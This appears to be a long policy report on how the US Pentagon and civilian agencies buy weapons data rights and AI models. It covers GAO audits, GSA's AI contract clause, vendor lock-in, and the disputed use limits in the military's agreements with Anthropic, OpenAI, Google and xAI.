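GAO accepts part of this argument. Officials told GAO that programs unsure of their needs sometimes ask for more rights than they will use, which can raise costs or lead contractors to refuse to bid. Demanding all rights at the start may therefore leave a buyer with fewer suppliers to choose from, which could increase the dependence it was trying to avoid. GAO gives no figures for how often contractors refuse to bid for this reason.

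The contractors' allies also dispute how much data rights matter to readiness. The Lexington Institute's opinion piece *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites another GAO study, of Army ground vehicles, in which parts shortages were the leading problem. For the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, they accounted for 70 percent of the shortfall in readiness. This is evidence against the idea that better licences would fix most idle equipment. However, a lack of data rights can itself cause a parts shortage. Maintainers are short of F/A-18 cables because a single vendor holds the rights. The Bradley figure does not show how many of the missing parts another company could have made with the right data.

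The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives industry's position that the Pentagon can already negotiate and pay for additional rights when it needs them. It also supports an ombudsman and mediation for disputes. But if the Pentagon waits to negotiate, it may by then have no other supplier to turn to. A right to take the data cheaply after the fact would shift the risk to the contractor, which would already have spent the money on development. The printing press owner in Klein and colleagues' example faces the same risk.

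### Repair rights in Congress

In 2025 both chambers of Congress passed versions of a measure requiring contractors to provide the technical data needed for repairs, and the White House publicly supported it, Fox News reported. Negotiators dropped the requirement from the final defense policy bill that December. In a statement from Warren's office, *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025), the measure's sponsors, Senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Tim Sheehy, pointed out that the secretaries of war, the Army and the Navy had all backed it. Roll Call credits the defeat to lobbying by contractors, so the Pentagon lost to them over data rights in Congress as well.

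Section 805 of the law that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 takes a milder step. It directs the Pentagon to identify gaps in its data rights and work with industry to close them, according to the Chamber of Commerce. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* advises contractors that the Pentagon may now ask to buy government purpose rights even for commercial products and services.

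The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. According to the Chamber, which opposes the change, both would make government purpose rights the default for everything a contractor delivers, and a company wanting tighter restrictions would have to justify them with "clear and convincing evidence". The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, and a motion to take up the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46, as POGO recorded. Democrats voted against the bills mainly because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), so the votes are weak evidence of how much support repair rights have. On December 3, Senate leaders were still trying to pass the defense bill as part of a year-end package, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

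The Pentagon has been slow to make the changes it can make without Congress. GAO recommended that it advise programs on getting rights late in a weapon's life, assess the software tools for checking deliveries, and share lessons between programs. The Pentagon agreed with all three recommendations, but GAO found that they were still open in September 2026 and that Congress had not clarified the manufacturing exception. The Pentagon expects to publish the new advice in July 2027. Its specialists say they lack the resources to assess the tools on their own.

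### How far the comparison with AI goes

A fighter stays in service for decades, and nothing else can replace it at short notice. In the bargaining model, this means the rival's value, R, is close to zero, so the supplier has very strong bargaining power. F/A-18 maintainers, for example, have been trying for more than ten years to get the rights to a cable, without success. By comparison, the Pentagon says it moved its classified work off Claude within eight months of its ultimatum.

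AI models also change much faster than fighters. Hegseth wants each new release quickly, so the military could have its greatest leverage several times a year, rather than perhaps a few times in the life of an aircraft. It gains less from this if more of its investment is in the things around the model, such as security approvals, Palantir's software and analysts' habits, which all outlast any one release. The Stryker shows that a buyer can hold a real competition for a new component and still be tied to the supplier of the underlying platform.

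The comparison between weapon systems and AI models is weakest for repair. With the right drawings and a spare part, a Marine can fix a control panel in four hours. A model that misreads intelligence reports has no equivalent drawings or replaceable part. Correcting it usually requires further training, which takes specialists, data and a lot of computing power. Even a government with full rights to a model would therefore need experts to improve it. The rights would be more useful for keeping an existing version running or letting another company work on it.

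The F-35 is probably the closest parallel to a rented AI model. Its program office receives official copies of technical data that are often out of date, so it contracts for access to the manufacturer's own systems to see the current version. The manufacturer therefore controls something the military needs every day, whereas Anthropic controlled only the next version of Claude.

The suppliers' position in GAO's five cases affected price, schedule and who could do the work, whether or not they intended it. Their restrictions covered copying and sharing data. No manufacturer in these cases told the military which missions it could fly or which targets it could attack. The audits are good evidence that a supplier can keep a customer waiting and paying for years, but they include no example of a supplier using the customer's dependence to maintain limits on how its product is used.

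## Government audits of AI and software purchases, and who owns what

Federal agencies mostly buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies a model's answers during the contract. They own much less of it than the military owns of a fighter jet or submarine, but they have several of the same problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency.

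GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. It chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. The sample also predates the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three rivals, which GAO mentions only briefly. The four Pentagon purchases were an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle, an Army program for shared AI infrastructure, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven program, which uses computer vision to find potential targets in imagery.

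### What made AI hard to buy

Officials at every agency GAO interviewed described the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, working within slow purchasing rules, defining requirements, testing, and understanding prices.

Maven officials struggled to work out, before signing, which rights they would need to keep later competitions open. Even after a two-day summit with lawyers, program staff and contracting staff, they wanted more training on the rights clauses. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial images, then found it could not share the results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. Some officials with more established programs concluded that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring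 algorithms. That seems sensible for frontier models, since an agency's data keeps its value when the agency changes models.

Agencies also lost some control over vendors when they bought quickly. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly, and officials then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They wrote more precise terms into later contracts. Another FEMA team used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, so it could not require the vendor to test its system after the award. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release puts similar pressure on the Pentagon's negotiators.

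The Army received proposals to license AI software for the combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licence fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army refused and began looking for cheaper terms. Refusing would have been harder once crews depended on the software.

A buyer also needs to know how good the alternatives are, and few agencies have the staff to find out. Veterans Affairs officials said they had too little technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing between bids. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. GSA runs its own tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher. Maven officials gave small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before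 committing to larger purchases, which keeps suppliers competing until the buyer has some evidence of how well the products work.

Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. GAO did not test this claim, but it fits Emil Michael's remark that Anthropic had been more willing than its rivals to place engineers with customers. If the officials are right, a rival with an equally good model would still start at a disadvantage, and a comparison of benchmark scores would understate the difficulty of switching.

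### Lessons that agencies did not record

None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. FEMA staff, for example, knew that their damage model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart but did not document this for colleagues who might use the same contract. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that each agency require lessons to be collected, including lessons about contract clauses, and all four agreed.

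By February 2026 agencies had retired three of the 13 systems, but these cases offer limited evidence of what it takes to leave an AI supplier. GAO gives no cost for ending or replacing any of them. Veterans Affairs kept no record of lessons from the one it dropped, a tool for detecting signs of suicide risk in survey responses that never entered regular use. All three were also much narrower than a general-purpose model. GAO did not measure the cost of replacing a frontier model in this audit or its earlier ones, though that figure would matter most for judging Anthropic's leverage.

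GAO warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. It recommended that the Pentagon write this guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then adapt it to their own needs. GAO also asked 13 private companies how they bought AI, and some stressed settling intellectual property and data rights during negotiations.

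The Pentagon agreed to all four recommendations but had not fully carried out any of them at GAO's last reported update. It had published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, but in May 2025 it was still reviewing a draft aid for AI purchasing decisions, so GAO rated the department-wide recommendation as partially addressed. The other three remained open. The Army and Navy were waiting for the department's AI office, while the Air Force expected to have its own guidance by January 2026. GAO later reported that a separate toolkit, planned since June 2022 and meant to include standard clauses on data rights, was still under development in September 2025. The Pentagon therefore signed its agreements with the four developers before it had finished its advice on what to ask for. That doesn't prove the agreements were poor, since individual negotiators may have known what they needed.

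### Software licences and a Navy cloud

GAO's work on ordinary software shows that a licence can make it expensive to change suppliers even when the government owns the data. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) covered the Army, Navy and Air Force and six of the Pentagon's technology projects. Some vendors charged extra if the military ran their software on another company's cloud. Others allowed only certain clouds, or sold a widely used program only in a bundle with other products.

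Two of the six projects reported such effects. Officials thought the other four might have avoided them because those projects had set up their software in the cloud from the start, rather than moving it there. Neither of the affected projects had analyzed the impact or planned how to reduce it, so the audit documents the practice but not its cost. In January 2025 the Pentagon promised guidance by the end of June 2026, nearly three years after the audit.

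GAO found similar practices in a later review of six civilian agencies, including the departments of Justice and Transportation, CIO Dive reported. In one case, a contractor moved an agency's data into a vendor's cloud and, when the contract ended, required the agency to pay to regain ownership of it.

The Navy recently found that it could not easily move one of its cloud systems to another provider. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) describes the system, which belongs to Naval Sea Systems Command, the organization that oversees the Navy's ships. G2OPs, a small business, had won the work in a 2021 competition, and the system ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In April 2025 the command asked Google, Amazon and Oracle, which were already on the Pentagon's shared cloud contract with Microsoft, whether they could take over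 the cloud services. They answered that they could not support the full system as it was configured, or could not do so in time. The command concluded that switching providers would require it to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", and gave Microsoft a three-year contract without competition.

The command had built on Azure's own services for databases, encryption key storage, monitoring and running packaged programs. Other clouds sell comparable services, but a program written for one company's version has to be adapted and retested for another's. The 2021 competition was for the contractor's job, and the choice of cloud came with it. Having four approved cloud companies four years later therefore gave the Navy little immediate bargaining power.

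The command made these statements to justify a purchase without competition, so it had a reason to stress how hard a move would be. But it also admitted the risk of lock-in, which reflects badly on it, and the rivals' answers support its account. Washington Technology gives no estimate of the cost of a rebuild, and the Navy redacted the value of the new contract. The obstacle was not permanent, because the command plans to adopt open standards for containers, which package a program with its supporting software so that it can run elsewhere.

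Containers would help less with changing AI models than with changing clouds. They can move the software that sends requests to a model from one cloud to another, but a new model may answer the same requests differently, so someone has to check whether its answers are good enough.

### Three kinds of agreement

The government's rights to a model depend partly on the type of agreement it signed. Standard defense contracts base data rights mainly on who paid for development, so they would give the government a weak claim to frontier models, which developers built largely with private money. Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford researchers cited by GAO, far more than the Pentagon's four agreements were worth.

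An agency that buys a commercial product gets it quickly but largely accepts the seller's terms. GSA's government-wide schedules are a catalog of pre-approved vendors and prices. Contracts on these schedules typically include the vendor's own licence or terms of use, along with a clause dealing with terms that conflict with federal law, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

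The Pentagon used a third type, the "other transaction" agreement, for its July 2025 deals with the four developers. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production, and they are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. They suit companies that worry about losing intellectual property or don't want to set up government-style accounting. They don't always include the default protections of an ordinary contract, so officials have to decide which ones to add. An agency could negotiate better data rights than a standard contract would give it, or end up with almost none. GAO has warned that the agreements also risk reducing accountability and transparency. Because so much is negotiated, the lack of finished guidance matters more than it would for a standard contract.

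### Who owns the parts of an AI system

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which sets out ownership in unusual detail. It was a buyer's opening proposal and claimed more for the government than vendors would normally offer. GSA has since revised it twice, but it remains a useful guide to what the two sides have to divide. The table combines its terms with the practical limits on moving each part.

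| Part | What it is | Usual owner | Can it move to another supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The model as the developer first trained it | Developer | No, unless the developer has published them |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model after extra training for one customer | Disputed; the March draft gave custom changes to the government | Rarely, because the changes depend on the base model |
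| Prompts | Questions, and standing instructions to the model | Government, for those it writes or commissions | Yes, but they need retesting |
| Connectors | Software that links the model to databases and tools | Whoever developed them, unless the contract gives them to the government | Sometimes, if they use open standards |
| Logs | Records of requests and of what the system did | Government, apart from purely technical measurements | Yes, if the government can export them |
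| Outputs | The model's answers | Government, if the contract provides for it | Yes |
| Evaluation sets | Test questions and the method of scoring answers | Government, if it created them | Yes |

The weights are the part the government is least likely to own. Under the March draft, the developer kept its base models and gave the government an "irrevocable" licence for the duration of the contract. The developer could not withdraw the licence before the contract ended, but the government would have no right to keep using the model afterwards. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the main exception. An agency can move such a model between clouds if the model's licence allows the use and the agency has the computers and staff to run it.

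Ownership of a fine-tuned model is harder to divide. Suppose an agency pays a developer to train a model further on several thousand intelligence reports. If the training adjusts all of the weights, the result combines the developer's original work with the changes the agency paid for, and nobody can run the changes alone. Some methods store the changes in a small separate file. The agency could own that file outright, but the file would work only with the model it was made for. The draft gave the government ownership of customized models but excluded intellectual property that existed before the contract. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that the line between the two could be difficult to draw in practice.

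An agency changing suppliers would probably get more from the fine-tuning material, because another developer could train its own model on the same reports. The agency would need to plan for this before the contract ended, because the draft required the vendor to delete all government data and custom work at that point unless the government directed otherwise.

Claude Gov may belong to Anthropic under the draft. Anthropic offers it to national security customers in general, and the draft excluded from government ownership anything a company develops independently, without using the government's confidential information. If so, the Pentagon could have used Claude Gov for a year and a half without gaining any claim to it.

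Prompts are easy to copy, but staff often write them by trial and error to suit one model. A standing instruction that gets concise summaries from one model may make another leave out too much. An agency that changes models still owns its prompts but has to repeat some of that trial and error.

The draft required open data formats and interfaces and prohibited technology that creates dependence on a vendor. If an integrator builds connectors between its platform and databases once and lets several models use them, the buyer can change models fairly cheaply but may depend more on the integrator, especially where the integrator owns the platform, as Palantir does with Maven. A model developer's bargaining power may therefore depend partly on another company's design choices.

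Logs and evaluation sets are less obvious assets, but they can make an agency's threat to leave more believable. With a log of real requests, the agency can give the same work to a rival's model and compare the answers, and with an evaluation set it can score them consistently. In the bargaining model, this means the buyer can learn what the rival is worth, R, before spending anything on moving. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government property and did not require the government to show them to the vendor. Keeping them secret is useful because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them.

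### The White House guidance and GSA's clause

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) ordered agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when buying AI. The order applies to contracts that agencies advertise or renew from about October 2025.

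Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk of switching vendors becoming too expensive. The memorandum suggests requiring the vendor to pass on knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and be open about licensing and prices. An agency that decides not to renew should agree with the vendor on how to transfer its data and in what format. If the developer keeps the weights, though, the agency can probably insist on model portability only for models produced under the contract.

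Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data or their systems' outputs unless the agency explicitly consents. OMB presents this as a rule for handling government data properly, but it also affects competition, because without it the vendor with the most government work could use data from that work to improve its model and pull further ahead of its rivals.

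Vought's guidance exempted the intelligence agencies and any AI bought as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified military networks. It therefore did not apply to Claude's classified work, but the Pentagon was free to adopt similar terms.

GSA's clause was the main later change. GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". In June GSA narrowed that licence and expressly protected data that contractors already owned, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).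 The June draft still gave the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, PubK reported. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but wanted GSA to narrow the ownership terms too.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. It took effect on October 19 as a policy that GSA can use while it prepares a formal rule. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The government may test a language model automatically and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor dealt with performance problems.

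The final clause also protects records that reveal how the government works, even if they contain none of its documents. For instance, a sudden rise in requests from one military command might suggest that it was preparing an operation. A vendor that could freely use such records would know more about its customer's needs than a rival bidding for the same work.

If the government ends an order because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs, but GSA capped that liability at 25 percent of the order's value. The cap applies to the cost of removing the old system, which may be small compared with the cost of retraining staff and getting a new one approved.

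The clause is for contracts that GSA runs for the whole government, so it does not automatically cover agreements the Pentagon negotiates directly with a developer. For the models on its classified networks, the Pentagon's rights still depend on what it negotiated in each agreement.

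## What the contracts say about limits on use

Most of the wording in the military's agreements with AI developers was secret until September 8, 2026, when the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of it. The Intercept had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Before the report, the best evidence was a few passages that OpenAI had chosen to publish in February and March.

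### The released documents

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. The agreements cover much more than access to a model. All four have an "information sharing" provision that lets the Pentagon give the developers test data for military uses and brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. The developers in turn report on what their models can do, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises.

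Anthropic's three rivals could therefore learn what the military needed while Claude was still the only frontier model on classified networks. That would have made each a better replacement for Claude, though the documents don't show how much the Pentagon shared with each company.

The government redacted many of the passages most relevant to limits on use. It withheld descriptions of the work it added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The release includes only one agreement for classified networks, a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

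### OpenAI's February clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28 and expanded on March 2, includes some of the contract wording. OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The contract wording it published is narrower than these red lines.

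The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The Pentagon doesn't need OpenAI's approval for any particular use, and may go ahead unless a law or a later clause prevents it. It could use the system to plan air strikes, rank targets for a commander to approve or translate intercepted foreign calls, if doing so is lawful. Under such wording, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force, as Defense One (2026) explained when Hegseth ordered similar wording into all AI contracts. OpenAI's clause adds that use must fit "operational requirements", which the military sets, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which the published passages don't identify.

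The next sentence bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause doesn't stop the system from directing it. The Pentagon writes the Department policy itself.

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense summarizes as requiring designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's ambiguities when it revised the directive. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official said at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The Pentagon could therefore argue that its policy calls for "judgment" rather than "control", and that the clause rules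 out very little. OpenAI could answer that both sides meant the same thing by the two words, which the published passages don't define.

The restriction on high-stakes decisions works the same way, since it covers only decisions that already require human approval under the same rules.

The passage on intelligence in OpenAI's contract mostly lists laws that bind the Pentagon anyway, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But because the contract lists them, OpenAI could call a violation a breach of contract, whereas a supplier would normally have little say in the matter. The passage also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could allow monitoring under fairly loose constraints.

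### What the March wording adds

Critics quickly noticed that the February text mentioned only "private information". That wording could have let the Pentagon use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract and told staff that the company had been wrong to rush the announcement.

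The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had not formally signed the text when Axios saw it on March 2. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's restrictions.

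This was a real concession, because the Pentagon buys such data. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. OpenAI's head of national security had told a member of the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercial data at scale. The March wording addresses the main gap between Anthropic's surveillance limit and an "any lawful use" clause.

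The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" affect how much of the gap it closes. Suppose an intelligence analyst buys phone location data for a whole city and asks the model to find everyone who met a suspected foreign agent. The target is foreign, but the answer includes a list of Americans and their movements. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the qualifier could make the prohibition ineffective in cases like this, because compliance would depend on how officials describe the task rather than on what the model produces. She suggested defining "domestic surveillance" to cover foreseeable side effects, or requiring special handling when they occur.

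Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance." Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but the published wording does leave the term undefined.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. None of the clauses OpenAI quoted contains that assurance. Carson didn't believe it was in the contract, partly because such a limit would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up such doubts only by releasing the contract.

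A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The concession fits Michael's argument that the real question was who decides. Tillipman notes that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions it could enforce, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. But the Pentagon was also in a weaker position than a week earlier. It had just ordered its only frontier model off the classified networks and needed to keep the replacement. Altman could also point to restless staff and customers, like the union leaders in Schelling's account.

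### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current rules even if it later changed them. The published passages only partly support this.

The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. However, the date appears in a sentence that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment. The sentence on human control refers only to undated "Department policy". The intelligence passage cites "applicable" Pentagon directives, which could easily mean whichever ones apply at the time of use. The years attached to the surveillance laws, 1947 and 1978, are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times.

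OpenAI could argue that the dated directive belongs with the sentence on human control, which comes right before it. The unpublished parts of the contract may also state the freeze more plainly. Tillipman thinks no outsider can assess how it works without the full agreement.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use the update to tighten the directive's definitions, since people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. If an update instead loosened the requirement for human judgment, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version governs their contract.

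Even if a freeze kept the text from ever changing, government lawyers could decide that the same words allow more than they used to, and the contract as published gives OpenAI no power to overrule them. Altman told employees that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the released documents, version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement, expanded the July 2025 deal. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that this version called for OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

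A military buyer has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, which is routine work for some officers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. The documents don't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

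OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But a separate form that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. The Intercept had also asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

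The government changed its account several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure, promised a full explanation, and then stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

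Bliss's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, since an active contract may have replaced an earlier one that contained the phrase. For OpenAI's account to be right, the two sides must have signed a different text under the same number, and the Pentagon must then have released the wrong one. That kind of mistake is quite possible in a large records request. But the lawyer's first answer was a specific confirmation, and the government has not explained how it came about. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading on Mission Models, and the government redacted its entire text. Releasing that section would show what the current agreement requires, although only the final P00003 could settle what OpenAI signed on February 6. (The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

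Nobody disputes that the Pentagon wanted the phrase, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company rejected a term the Pentagon had asked for and still got the contract. This would have happened around the time the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were going badly and a second supplier was especially valuable.

### Google, xAI and the terms Anthropic rejected

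Much less of the other developers' contract wording is available. The news site NCT, citing a Guardian report, said that seven companies, including Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had accepted "any lawful use" in classified environments by about the start of May 2026. Their agreements may still contain other restrictions, since OpenAI's contract combines "all lawful purposes" with several. Altman, whose company competes with xAI, told his staff he assumed xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

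| | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Wanted a ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Both sides' statements and court findings; not the text it rejected |
| OpenAI | Barred where law or policy requires human control | Barred if intentional, including with purchased data | Passages the company published; a redacted amendment |
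| Google and xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Redacted prototype agreements; reports that they accepted "any lawful use" |

The offer Anthropic turned down may have resembled OpenAI's February text. Michael had offered to acknowledge existing laws and policies in writing, and OpenAI's clauses do roughly that. Anthropic complained of legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards at will, and a phrase like "in any case where" could fit that description. Without the rejected draft, this is an inference. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer.

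OpenAI also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is hard to accept on the wording alone, because Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did not depend on what Pentagon policy required. OpenAI's argument relies mainly on its safety stack, the classifiers, filters and monitoring it runs around the model.

The published passages don't specify what would happen if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. Tillipman asks which would then prevail, the Pentagon's right to use the AI for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards.

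### What ending a contract achieves

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would first have to learn of the violation, and by then the military would already have used the model in a way the contract forbids. Ending the contract would also withdraw the model from every other task, including those OpenAI supports.

Federal contracts also favor the government. An agency can usually end one for its own convenience or order changes to the work. Under the ordinary purchasing rules, a contractor that objects generally has to keep working and claim compensation afterwards, and a decision may take months or years. Those rules don't automatically cover "other transaction" agreements like the July 2025 deals. Tillipman explains that under these agreements, a developer has only the dispute procedures and termination rights it negotiated. OpenAI has not published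 its terms on disputes or termination.

The $200 million ceiling on each of those agreements limits the direct financial cost of leaving, but the developer could lose other government work too. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, even where the company is only a subcontractor. A single withdrawal under agreed terms may not count as repeated conduct, but a developer would have to consider the risk.

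Agencies can keep using a company covered by the termination rule for up to a year if national security requires it and they report the exception to the White House. This gives them time to switch suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the rule as part of an effort to prevent more disputes like the one with Anthropic.

When the military has no replacement for a developer, the developer's threat to leave is most powerful, but the government also has the strongest reason to override it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using it until a substitute was ready.

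A developer may not be a party to the military's contract. If its model reaches the military inside an integrator's product, the limits on use may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. In 2023, OpenAI's own policy prohibited military use, but the Pentagon had access to its models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and sold it under different policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

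### Standard clauses

When Hegseth's January memorandum ordered standard "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, the Pentagon had not published that wording, according to LexBlog. The memorandum also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. On that reading, OpenAI's safety stack conflicts with Pentagon policy whenever it blocks a lawful use.

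GSA's first draft of a clause for civilian agencies, in March, dealt with refusals more directly. It proposed a broad licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. It would presumably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own usage policy, but could have left in place any tendency to refuse that came from training. The draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the licence terms for a particular order.

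Crowell & Moring reported that GSA narrowed the proposed licence in June after strong objections from industry. GSA had asked for public comments, so vendors could oppose the wording together. But the Pentagon negotiated with developers one at a time, and each knew that a rival might accept what it refused.

The Pentagon is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, and without legislation its requirements can also become rules for the wider industry, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

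### Contracts or legislation

Tillipman's broader criticism is that the United States has begun to regulate military AI by contract. A contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it in private, whereas a statute goes through public debate, applies to everyone and lasts until Congress changes it. OpenAI, for example, renegotiated its limits on domestic surveillance over a few days, and the public learned of the new terms from its chief executive's posts on X.

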